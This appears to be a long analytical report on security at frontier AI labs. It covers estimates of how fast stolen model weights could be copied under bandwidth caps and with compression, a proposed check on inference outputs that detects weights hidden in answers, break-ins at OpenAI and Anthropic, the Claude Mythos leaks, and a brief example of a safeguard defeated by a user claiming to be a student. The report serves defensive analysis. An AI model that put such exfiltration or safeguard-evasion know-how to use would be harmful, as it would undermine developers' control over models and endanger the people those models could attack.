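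RAND includes hardware limits on outgoing data among its SL4 measures, but its experts disagreed sharply about them. Some considered them extremely useful and little trouble for customers, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Both positions make sense, depending on the model. A page of plain text is about 3,000 bytes. If the average user generates ten pages a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a cap of 1 megabyte a second is enough for almost 3 million users, provided requests are spread evenly over the day. That is plenty for an unreleased model that only employees use, but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, especially one that also sends pictures and audio.

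Compressing the weights would make them faster to steal. A thief can compress a model more than a developer who needs it to keep running well, because the thief can repair the damage afterward with further training. Brown and colleagues report that this allows compression by a factor of 16 to 100, which they calculate reduces the time for a theft from months to days. Those factors are relative to 16-bit weights, so for the one-byte weights in this example they would be 8 to 50.

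| Size of the file | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed (1.05 terabytes) | 2.3 hours | 12 days |
| Compressed 8 times | 18 minutes | 1.5 days |
| Compressed 50 times | 3 minutes | 6 hours |

With a 5% daily chance of detection, compressing the file 8 times raises the thief's chance of success under the cap from 54% to about 93%. The evidence for 8-fold compression comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about one seven-hundredth the size of the one in the example. Its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam fell by only 1.6%. The 50-fold figure is much more speculative. Larger models seemed easier to compress, judging by how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, but the largest repaired model tested had only 7 billion parameters.

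Defenders can greatly slow one method of theft. A model's answers have to leave the data center, so a thief who controls a server might try to hide pieces of the weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking the answers on a second, trusted machine. Given the same prompt and the same random numbers, a model should produce almost exactly the same words again, so an answer that differs too much is suspicious. On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check slowed hidden copying by a factor of more than 200. A co-author works at Anthropic, so at least one leading developer knows about the method, though this doesn't show that Anthropic uses it.

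If the two effects multiply, the 1.5 days for the compressed file become about 300 days. In the earlier example, published models caught up with a closed one after nine months, so an equivalent would be freely available before this thief finished copying the file. However, the check covers only the answers that go to users, so it would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a storage drive or someone from stealing a copy on a badly protected machine.

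Brown and colleagues' preferred defense is a watermark, like the one Mistral said it had put in miqu. A watermark is cheap and fairly hard to remove, but it helps only after the weights have been stolen, and only if the developer can get hold of the suspected copy.

### Theft by a state compared with a public leak

A state that has stolen a model has good reasons to keep quiet, since publishing the file would give away its advantage and alert the victim. If the copy stayed on government machines, the watermark would be of little use.

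A company might not find out for years that its weights had been stolen. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told RAND's researchers that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. The Financial Times' sources described a weakness, not a theft. No theft has been publicly confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

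A secret theft helps the government behind it far more than a public leak like LLaMA's helps each of the many people who get the weights, because the government already has the computers and specialists to use them. Arnold fears that China could achieve military and economic superiority with advanced AI that it had built or stolen. He considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American labs. He cites a long record of intellectual property theft from technology firms, which makes an attempt plausible but doesn't show that one has succeeded.

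A stolen model loses value as newer ones come out, but a spy who remains inside the network can copy each new model, perhaps before its release.

After a public leak, the developer can warn its customers, software companies can hurry to fix the flaws the model can find, and officials can plan for misuse. None of this happens after a secret theft, because the people who would respond don't know about it. Even if the victim's government learns of the theft, it may stay silent to protect its source. This is a good reason to follow Wasil and colleagues' advice that the government ensure protections are in place before companies develop sufficiently capable systems.

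Arnold describes the opposing view, that AI companies already have strong reasons to act responsibly and don't want Chinese domination either. But their commercial reasons are weakest when the thief is a foreign agency. A developer could lose customers after a public leak, but it might not lose a single subscription if a foreign agency used the model in secret. The measures needed to keep that agency out would also slow the developer's research and help its competitors. The best argument for Neuberger's position is that a requirement applying to all developers would remove much of this disadvantage.

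### The warning about cryptography

The ratings were worrying in themselves, and more so because they came out two days after an unusual warning from the NSA. On 2 December the agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems and should also withstand future quantum computers.

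The public got mixed messages about the danger. The NSA called it a "significant threat", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies denied that there was an immediate and widespread threat. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details, according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Anthropic had also published theoretical findings on cryptography that Monday, but a US official said they were a different matter. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

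On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They did not announce a working tool, though some news reports claimed that they had developed software capable of breaking encryption.

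These findings gave spies a new target. World Journal reports the NSA's view that an adversary who obtained them, by theft or through its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. Foreign governments may already have some of that data. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which intelligence agencies store encrypted messages until they can read them. Better cryptography won't protect messages that have already been copied.

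CBS News also raises the possibility that outsiders could steal such code-breaking methods from the labs. Unlike the weights, the methods are not protected by their size, because a description of one might take up 100 kilobytes, which would pass through the 1-megabyte cap in a tenth of a second. For much the same reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a separate five-level scale for research know-how in July 2026, and counted 44 ways of obtaining such know-how. The Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that documents are also easier to reach than weights.

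Someone who stole the model instead of the document might be able to repeat the discovery and then look for others. The companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but a thief could remove or avoid many of those safeguards. How much a thief could achieve is unclear, because the companies have not revealed how much expert guidance the models needed.

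The companies used coordinated disclosure for the weaknesses, telling the government first and consulting it about what to publish and when. They had no such control over the release of the security ratings. Even with this care, adversaries learned from the announcement that there is something to find, but if the companies had said nothing, everyone else would have had no reason to hurry. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* relays Axios's description of the dilemma, which is how to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI.

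The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to questions. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is probably right about states with strong models of their own, but suspending the research would leave fewer results for other states to steal.

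The companies also need post-quantum cryptography for their own systems. RAND lists flaws in the encryption that controls access to a model's weights as one way to reach them, so a thief who could break that encryption might get further into a lab's network. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with their most critical systems.

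## Break-ins that reached staff messages and code at OpenAI and Anthropic

Intruders have broken into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but no one has reported that they took model weights. In the earliest known case, in early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times made the break-in public in July 2024, in an article that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

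### The 2023 break-in and OpenAI's silence

The article's two unnamed sources, who knew about the incident, said the hacker had not got into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, and Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) adds that they told the board. The executives did not tell the public or the FBI.

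The same two people said the executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security, since they thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to other points in the article, but the quoted remarks did not dispute this account.

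The executives' belief about the hacker's identity was worth checking, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to check it. Their reason for not telling the public, that no customer data was stolen, is more troubling where safety evaluations are concerned. Evaluations contain no customer data either, so by that standard OpenAI could keep quiet even if an intruder read every safety finding it had.

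After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said he was fired for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

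Keeping break-ins quiet was easier to defend when the models were weaker. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times in 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else had it. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reporting such incidents to the federal government.

### Hacktron's test of OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small cybersecurity company, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach the company's internal code. They combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a mistake in OpenAI's login system. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) reports that they got from the initial discovery to the code repository in less than 72 hours.

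The researchers proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had got in. They then stopped testing, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revoked the affected login sessions.

Accounts of what the researchers reached differ slightly. Digital Trends' *Security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI* reports that the team could browse a repository that held much of OpenAI's know-how but not the weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, the researchers say they neither studied nor downloaded the source code. Both accounts can be true, but the second relies on Hacktron's own statement. Hacktron also points out that employees can connect their accounts to email and to Slack, a workplace messaging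 service, so a real attacker could have gone much further.

Some headlines blurred the difference between having access and using it. Hacktron's *メディア*, a list of the firm's press coverage, includes one headline in which the team "accessed its source code" and another about whether the test went too far. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) could suggest that the researchers had broken into the chatbot itself, when they had taken over some of its users' accounts.

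NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* says the widely repeated cost of under $3,000 covered AI use for the whole two-month project, which also found flaws in systems at Slack, Zoom and Meta. The OpenAI part must have cost less, but the figure leaves out the time of three skilled people. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* stresses that a human directed the operation throughout.

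Claude Opus 4.8 failed to produce a working attack over several sessions, and the researchers succeeded only after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. They had a version for vetted security professionals with some restrictions relaxed, which an ordinary criminal would not have had.

OpenAI thanked Hacktron and paid it a $6,500 bounty. In a comment added to Hacktron's account, OpenAI said that its bounty program explicitly excluded tests of the forum and that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. Financial Express's description of the exercise as an "authorized security assessment" is therefore only partly right.

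The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on 17 September, nearly eight weeks after the repair, so the publicity did not help attackers exploit the flaw at OpenAI. The report also warned other organizations that used the same forum software to update it.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

On 26 October the Washington Post reported that a startup called Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded the startup months earlier. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic gets from other companies. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports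 that the test was part of a program that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses, and that the Post had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which contained contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said that the researchers had not reached customers' messages, Claude's answers, source code or weights, and Cathedral's reported claims include none of these. The two companies agree on roughly what Cathedral reached but dispute how serious it was and how Cathedral behaved.

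Anthropic says the researchers spent several days attacking its own software directly, without success, before they turned to the outside vendors' products. The "12 hours" in the headlines leaves out those days. Hacktron's 72 hours covers a different stretch of work, so comparing the two figures can't show which company is easier to break into.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences. It also says the firm broke the program's rules by failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems. An incomplete disclosure would matter because a company can't properly check the damage without knowing where the intruder went. Cathedral responds that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, since a firm can access very little data and still fail to report some of it.

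TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had shut off access the same day. The word "some" means the monitoring may have missed other activity. Infobae, an Argentine news site, objects that detecting an intruder is not the same as stopping one, since Cathedral had still reached the salaries and transcripts.

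Cathedral and Anthropic each had a lot to gain from their own account of the incident. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, has raised $160 million and recently won contracts from three federal agencies. Infobae says a frightening report is its best advertising. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public only hours before the story came out, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, so it had a strong reason to downplay the incident.

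An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The administration is a Cathedral customer and has quarreled with Anthropic. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that the Pentagon had earlier restricted military use of Anthropic's products because the company refused to develop autonomous weapons. The official's reasoning is still sound, because Anthropic had already admitted in August that it could not reliably keep out the most advanced government-backed hackers.

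Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, gave the most independent opinion. He reviewed the findings at the Post's request and judged that Cathedral had found something serious. He thought that connecting outside applications to company systems is a major problem for the whole industry, but that Anthropic could have handled it much better. His opinion supports Cathedral on the severity of the flaws, but does little to settle whether Cathedral disclosed all its activity, because he was reviewing the firm's own findings.

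Other specialists cited by TRT Haber attributed the case to a basic lapse in how Anthropic managed outside software, not to a sophisticated AI attack. Anthropic says it has no sign that anyone else used the flaws. It switched off the affected services until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed the flaws.

In November, OpenAI hired Cathedral to test its systems. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that OpenAI also planned to quadruple its rewards for critical findings. It also made Hacktron a partner, and Zhang writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the work will prioritize connections with third-party services. The two break-ins probably encouraged these steps, but they were not the only cause. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman links the added urgency of the company's internal security work to the Hugging Face incident,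 in which OpenAI's own agents were the attackers.

### The alleged recorder at OpenAI

On 13 October the US Justice Department announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations. The FBI had arrested him four days earlier. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room where staff often discussed research and product plans. Employees found the device on 30 September, about two days after its installation. These are allegations, and the charge doesn't mean that he captured any conversations.

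OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but that statement doesn't cover what people said in the room. The company also said it had evidence that he planned to place more recorders around the building.

The attorney general called the theft of such technology a serious threat to national security. He emphasized that the accused was a Saudi citizen, but nationality is not evidence that he worked for a government. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint contains no explanation of what he wanted to do with the recordings.

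If the allegations are true, the recorder was meant to capture information that controls on files could not protect. The room had no security camera at the time, and the complaint says the engineer was not authorized to use it.

### Why safety findings are easier to reach than weights

Infobae likens every AI lab to two companies. One builds the model under tight security, while the other pays salaries, sells subscriptions and chats on Slack using the same tools as an ordinary business. Its writer concludes that the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic did not breach the model-building side.

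These break-ins are weak evidence that the model weights are secure, because Hacktron stopped voluntarily once it had proved its point and the engineer was allegedly after conversations. Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are somewhat better evidence that the company protects its core systems more strongly, but a few days of effort by a startup is a weak test. The ratings at or just below SL3 suggest that a capable state could get much further.

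Still, the weights are better protected, because nobody needs to read them. Software can run the model for employees and customers without giving them a copy, so a developer can keep the file on a few guarded machines and let very few people access it.

Testers have to share a safety finding before others can act on it. Suppose they discover that an unreleased model will help with a cyberattack if the user claims to be a student. The engineers who train the model need the details to fix it, managers need the result to decide whether to delay the launch, and lawyers and communications staff have to work on the system card. The finding ends up in messages, slides and automatic meeting transcripts, often in software that another company wrote and runs.

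Written discussion is also far easier to copy. If a company's 5,000 employees each write two pages of messages a day, at 3,000 bytes a page, they produce 30 megabytes a day, or about 11 gigabytes a year. That is about a hundredth of the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. A thief limited to 1 megabyte a second, who would need 12 days to copy the model's weights, could copy a year of messages in about three hours. A limit on the developer's own data center wouldn't apply to messages stored on a vendor's servers.

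Infobae blames competition between labs, since securing the sales software takes engineers' time away from the next model. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had complained that a project of this importance should not run from a private company's Slack. The time that security takes is surely part of the problem, but restricting all discussion of safety to the most secure systems would also do harm. Fewer employees would see bad results, and those who did would find it harder to ask a colleague on another team whether the company was taking the results seriously.

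A developer could instead keep the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard on restricted systems and circulate the general result more widely. Those prompts are the most useful part for a criminal, and only the people repairing the safeguard need them. Deleting old meeting transcripts would also help, with little disruption to anyone's work.

Evaluations will probably leak more often than weights, and much of the leaked material will be staff messages. A tester might write that the new model "did it again, about one time in ten" without mentioning that the testers had switched off the monitoring or made only ten runs. The message may also predate the repair. Colleagues would know this, but a reporter or a foreign analyst might not. An intruder who wanted to hurt the company could pick the most alarming message out of thousands and release it on the day of a share sale. To correct the impression,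 the developer might have to publish the rest of the test, including details it had good reasons to keep from attackers.

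## Claude Mythos in spring 2026, from exposed drafts to unauthorised users

In less than two weeks in spring 2026, outsiders obtained two draft announcements from Anthropic and the source code of its programming tool, and gained access to a model that the company considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic exposed the drafts and source code by mistake, and outsiders reached the model through a contractor's login. No one has reported that model weights left the company in any of these cases.

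### The draft announcements

The drafts were among nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic's publishing software had left open by default, and Fortune first reported the leak in late March. The Decoder reports that they were two versions of one blog post, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara. The subtitle of the Capybara version still used the name Claude Mythos. Anthropic told Fortune that these were early drafts of content it was considering publishing.

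In the drafts, Anthropic described a model that was larger and more intelligent than its Opus models, previously its best, and claimed much higher scores in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and would be followed by a wave of similar models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to start with a small group of customers who would try the model on cybersecurity work. Anthropic also wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release, because it was very expensive to run.

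The published accounts of the drafts contain no test conditions or failure rates to support these strong claims. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, and a spokesperson called it a "step change" and the most capable the company had built. Readers therefore had more information than a source-based report would have given them, but all of it came from Anthropic.

The drafts were of little practical use to criminals. Rivals learned roughly what the coming model would be and that it would be expensive. No report mentions weights among the exposed files.

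### The source code of Claude Code

On 31 March Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with Claude. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the package accidentally included a source map of about 60 megabytes. Programmers use source maps in debugging to trace the compact code a computer runs back to the code people wrote. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code, about 500,000 lines. Within hours, developers had copied the code across GitHub.

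Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak included no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, counted roughly 1,900 files and reported that Claude's weights were not among them. She thought the leak could be more damaging to Anthropic than the exposed drafts. Some of Claude Code's ability comes from its harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other tools and limits what it may do. A competitor could study the harness and build a better one for a different model.

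The code also contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic seemed to have finished but not released. One would let Claude Code keep working while the user was idle, and another would let it review a finished session for lessons to apply later. Axios considered this roadmap the main new information, since outside developers had already worked out much of how Claude Code operated. An early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source code in February 2025.

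Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, found further evidence in the code from the second leak that Anthropic was preparing to launch Capybara. Paz also told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal interfaces might help sophisticated attackers understand how the company runs its models and get around its safeguards. That is a reasonable worry, but nobody reported such an attack.

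Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the copies under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets copyright owners demand takedowns. Ars Technica reports that Anthropic's notice listed the repository with the leaked code and nearly 100 forks, which are copies that other users make to work on a project. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, explaining that Anthropic had alleged in the notice that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

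Many of the disabled repositories were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository, and their owners had copied only what the company had chosen to publish. GitHub has since restored them. About eighty repositories went offline for each one Anthropic named, yet Ars Technica still expected the company to struggle to contain the code. Meta's 2023 takedown request for LLaMA was similarly ineffective, but it targeted someone who was sharing the weights.

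### Unauthorized access on launch day

Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations.

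On the same day, a handful of people not on the list began using it. They belonged to a private Discord chat group that looks for information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and worked out the model's location with the help of data from an earlier breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI.

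The public learned of this two weeks later, on 21 April, from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The report relied on documentation and one unnamed person, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. This is unusually good support for an anonymous account, but the demonstration could only prove that the group had access. Only the source's word supported the claim that the group had avoided hacking, and a source who feared reprisal had reason to make the group sound harmless. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

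Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor. The wording suggests that the company first heard of the problem from Bloomberg, although its own monitoring may have detected something earlier. No one reported that the group had obtained the weights.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". He argued that Anthropic's restrictions were only as strong as the weakest organization with a login. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought such a lapse was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

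Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence. An intelligence service could plausibly recruit a contractor, but the Discord group succeeded because one of its members already worked for a contractor. Its success therefore doesn't show that an outsider without such a contact could get in as easily.

### How access became a "leaked model"

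Bloomberg reported in its headline that unauthorized users were accessing the model. Two days later, Fortune published *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article's opening sentence correctly described unauthorized access, but people who saw only the headline would have thought the group had distributed the model. The news aggregator AllSides ran the same headline.

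Less careful sites exaggerated the story further. Daily AI Bites' *Anthropic's 'Too Dangerous to Release' AI Just Leaked to Hackers* (2026) compared the model to a nuclear weapon that had fallen into unknown hands, although Bloomberg's source had described the users as AI enthusiasts who stayed away from hacking.

The choice of verb affects what readers think they should do. Anthropic could end the Discord group's access by closing an account, but it could not have recalled leaked weights, just as Meta could not recall LLaMA's. The incident was still serious because anyone who used such a model for two weeks could have collected a list of software flaws, which closing the account would not erase.

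People understandably mistook the third incident for a leak, because Fortune had already reported two real leaks from Anthropic within a month, one of them about the same model.

### How well the drafts' claims held up

The official announcement included some of the evidence missing from the drafts. Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

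Outsiders could check these three examples because developers had already repaired them. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of the flaw. A hash is a short code computed from a longer text. It doesn't reveal the text, so publishing it doesn't help attackers. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had written the description by April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not making available commercially.

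The best early outside check came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack that Kimi K3 later completed once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

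The institute qualified this result because the network was undefended and the testers had told the model to attack it. It concluded that the model could take over small, weakly defended systems once someone had got it inside, but could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the office computers before it reached the machinery.

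Journalists drew opposite lessons from this test. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack, while Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, led with the institute's uncertainty about defended systems. The text supported both, but a reader who saw only one article would have missed half of the result.

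The 3-in-10 figure also went out of date within weeks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This result alone could be luck, because the 30-point increase has a standard error of about 21 points. But the newer version also completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement much more likely.

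By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. This supports the drafts' prediction that similar models would soon follow, and shows how quickly a claim like "far ahead of any other AI model" can become outdated.

In June the research organization Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), two skills the drafts had lumped together. On a combined score from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

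Epoch AI also explains why people disagreed about whether Mythos was special. Some early tests, including the institute's first, used a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners. The weaker version was close to GPT-5.5. Some tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with the model's help, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this kind of work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, software that had already been checked very thoroughly. Curl's lead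 developer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

The drafts' claim of a large lead therefore held up well for exploits and remains unproven for finding flaws.

### Security companies' share prices

Investors had reacted long before any of this evidence existed. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply on 27 March, after Fortune reported on the drafts. According to Saifutdinova, a reporter for the investment site Oninvest, CrowdStrike fell as much as 7.8% during the day and Palo Alto Networks as much as 8.2%, before both recovered slightly. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* relays Bloomberg's view that Fortune's report caused the fall.

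The wider market also fell that day. ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* puts the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at about 1%. That can explain only a small part of a drop of 6% or more, even given that technology shares tend to swing more than the index.

Cybersecurity stocks also fell after two official Anthropic announcements, which helps to separate the effect of the leak from the effect of the news. In February, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws, and Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* reports steep losses across the sector. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* describes the second fall, on a Thursday after the official Mythos announcement.

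| What investors learned | How they learned it | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had a new tool for finding flaws (February) | Product launch | Down 9.6% | Down more than 10% | Weak quarterly results at Palo Alto Networks |
| Anthropic was testing Mythos (27 March) | Leaked drafts | Down 6.3% | Down 6.6% | A fall of about 1% in the wider market |
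| Anthropic was giving Mythos to selected companies (April) | Official announcement | Down 7.5% | Down 3.9% | Doubts about software companies generally |

The March figures were taken during the trading day, and the February ones seem to cover a whole week, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, planned announcements produced falls about as large as the leak did. The leak mainly determined when investors heard that Anthropic was getting better at security work.

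It is less clear what investors feared. StockStory's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026) reports a fear that the model would become so good at detecting threats that companies would buy fewer security products. Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026) reports nearly the opposite view from analysts at the investment bank Stephens, who thought that models like Mythos might increase the number of attacks, giving companies more reason to pay for protection.

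Some explanations given to investors were wrong. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), a broker's note from the day of the fall, misidentified the leaked product as Claude Code Security, which Anthropic had launched the month before.

Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell in March after reports on the drafts, which did not mention that both companies would be among the first to get the model. The shares fell again after Anthropic named both as partners on 7 April, so the missing context may not explain the March fall.

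### Banks and the US government

On the day of the official announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks in Washington to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported the meeting, citing unnamed sources. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, then confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* counts five banks at the meeting, each large enough that its failure could endanger the financial system.

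Many of the executives were already in town for another event, so the meeting was perhaps less dramatic than the word "summons" suggests. Still, it was unusual for two such senior officials to brief banks about one company's product.

There is no evidence that the leaked drafts led to this meeting. Anthropic's announcement said it had been in ongoing discussions with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defense. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell considers the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The drafts may have made the bankers more willing to listen, but the officials had better information from Anthropic itself.

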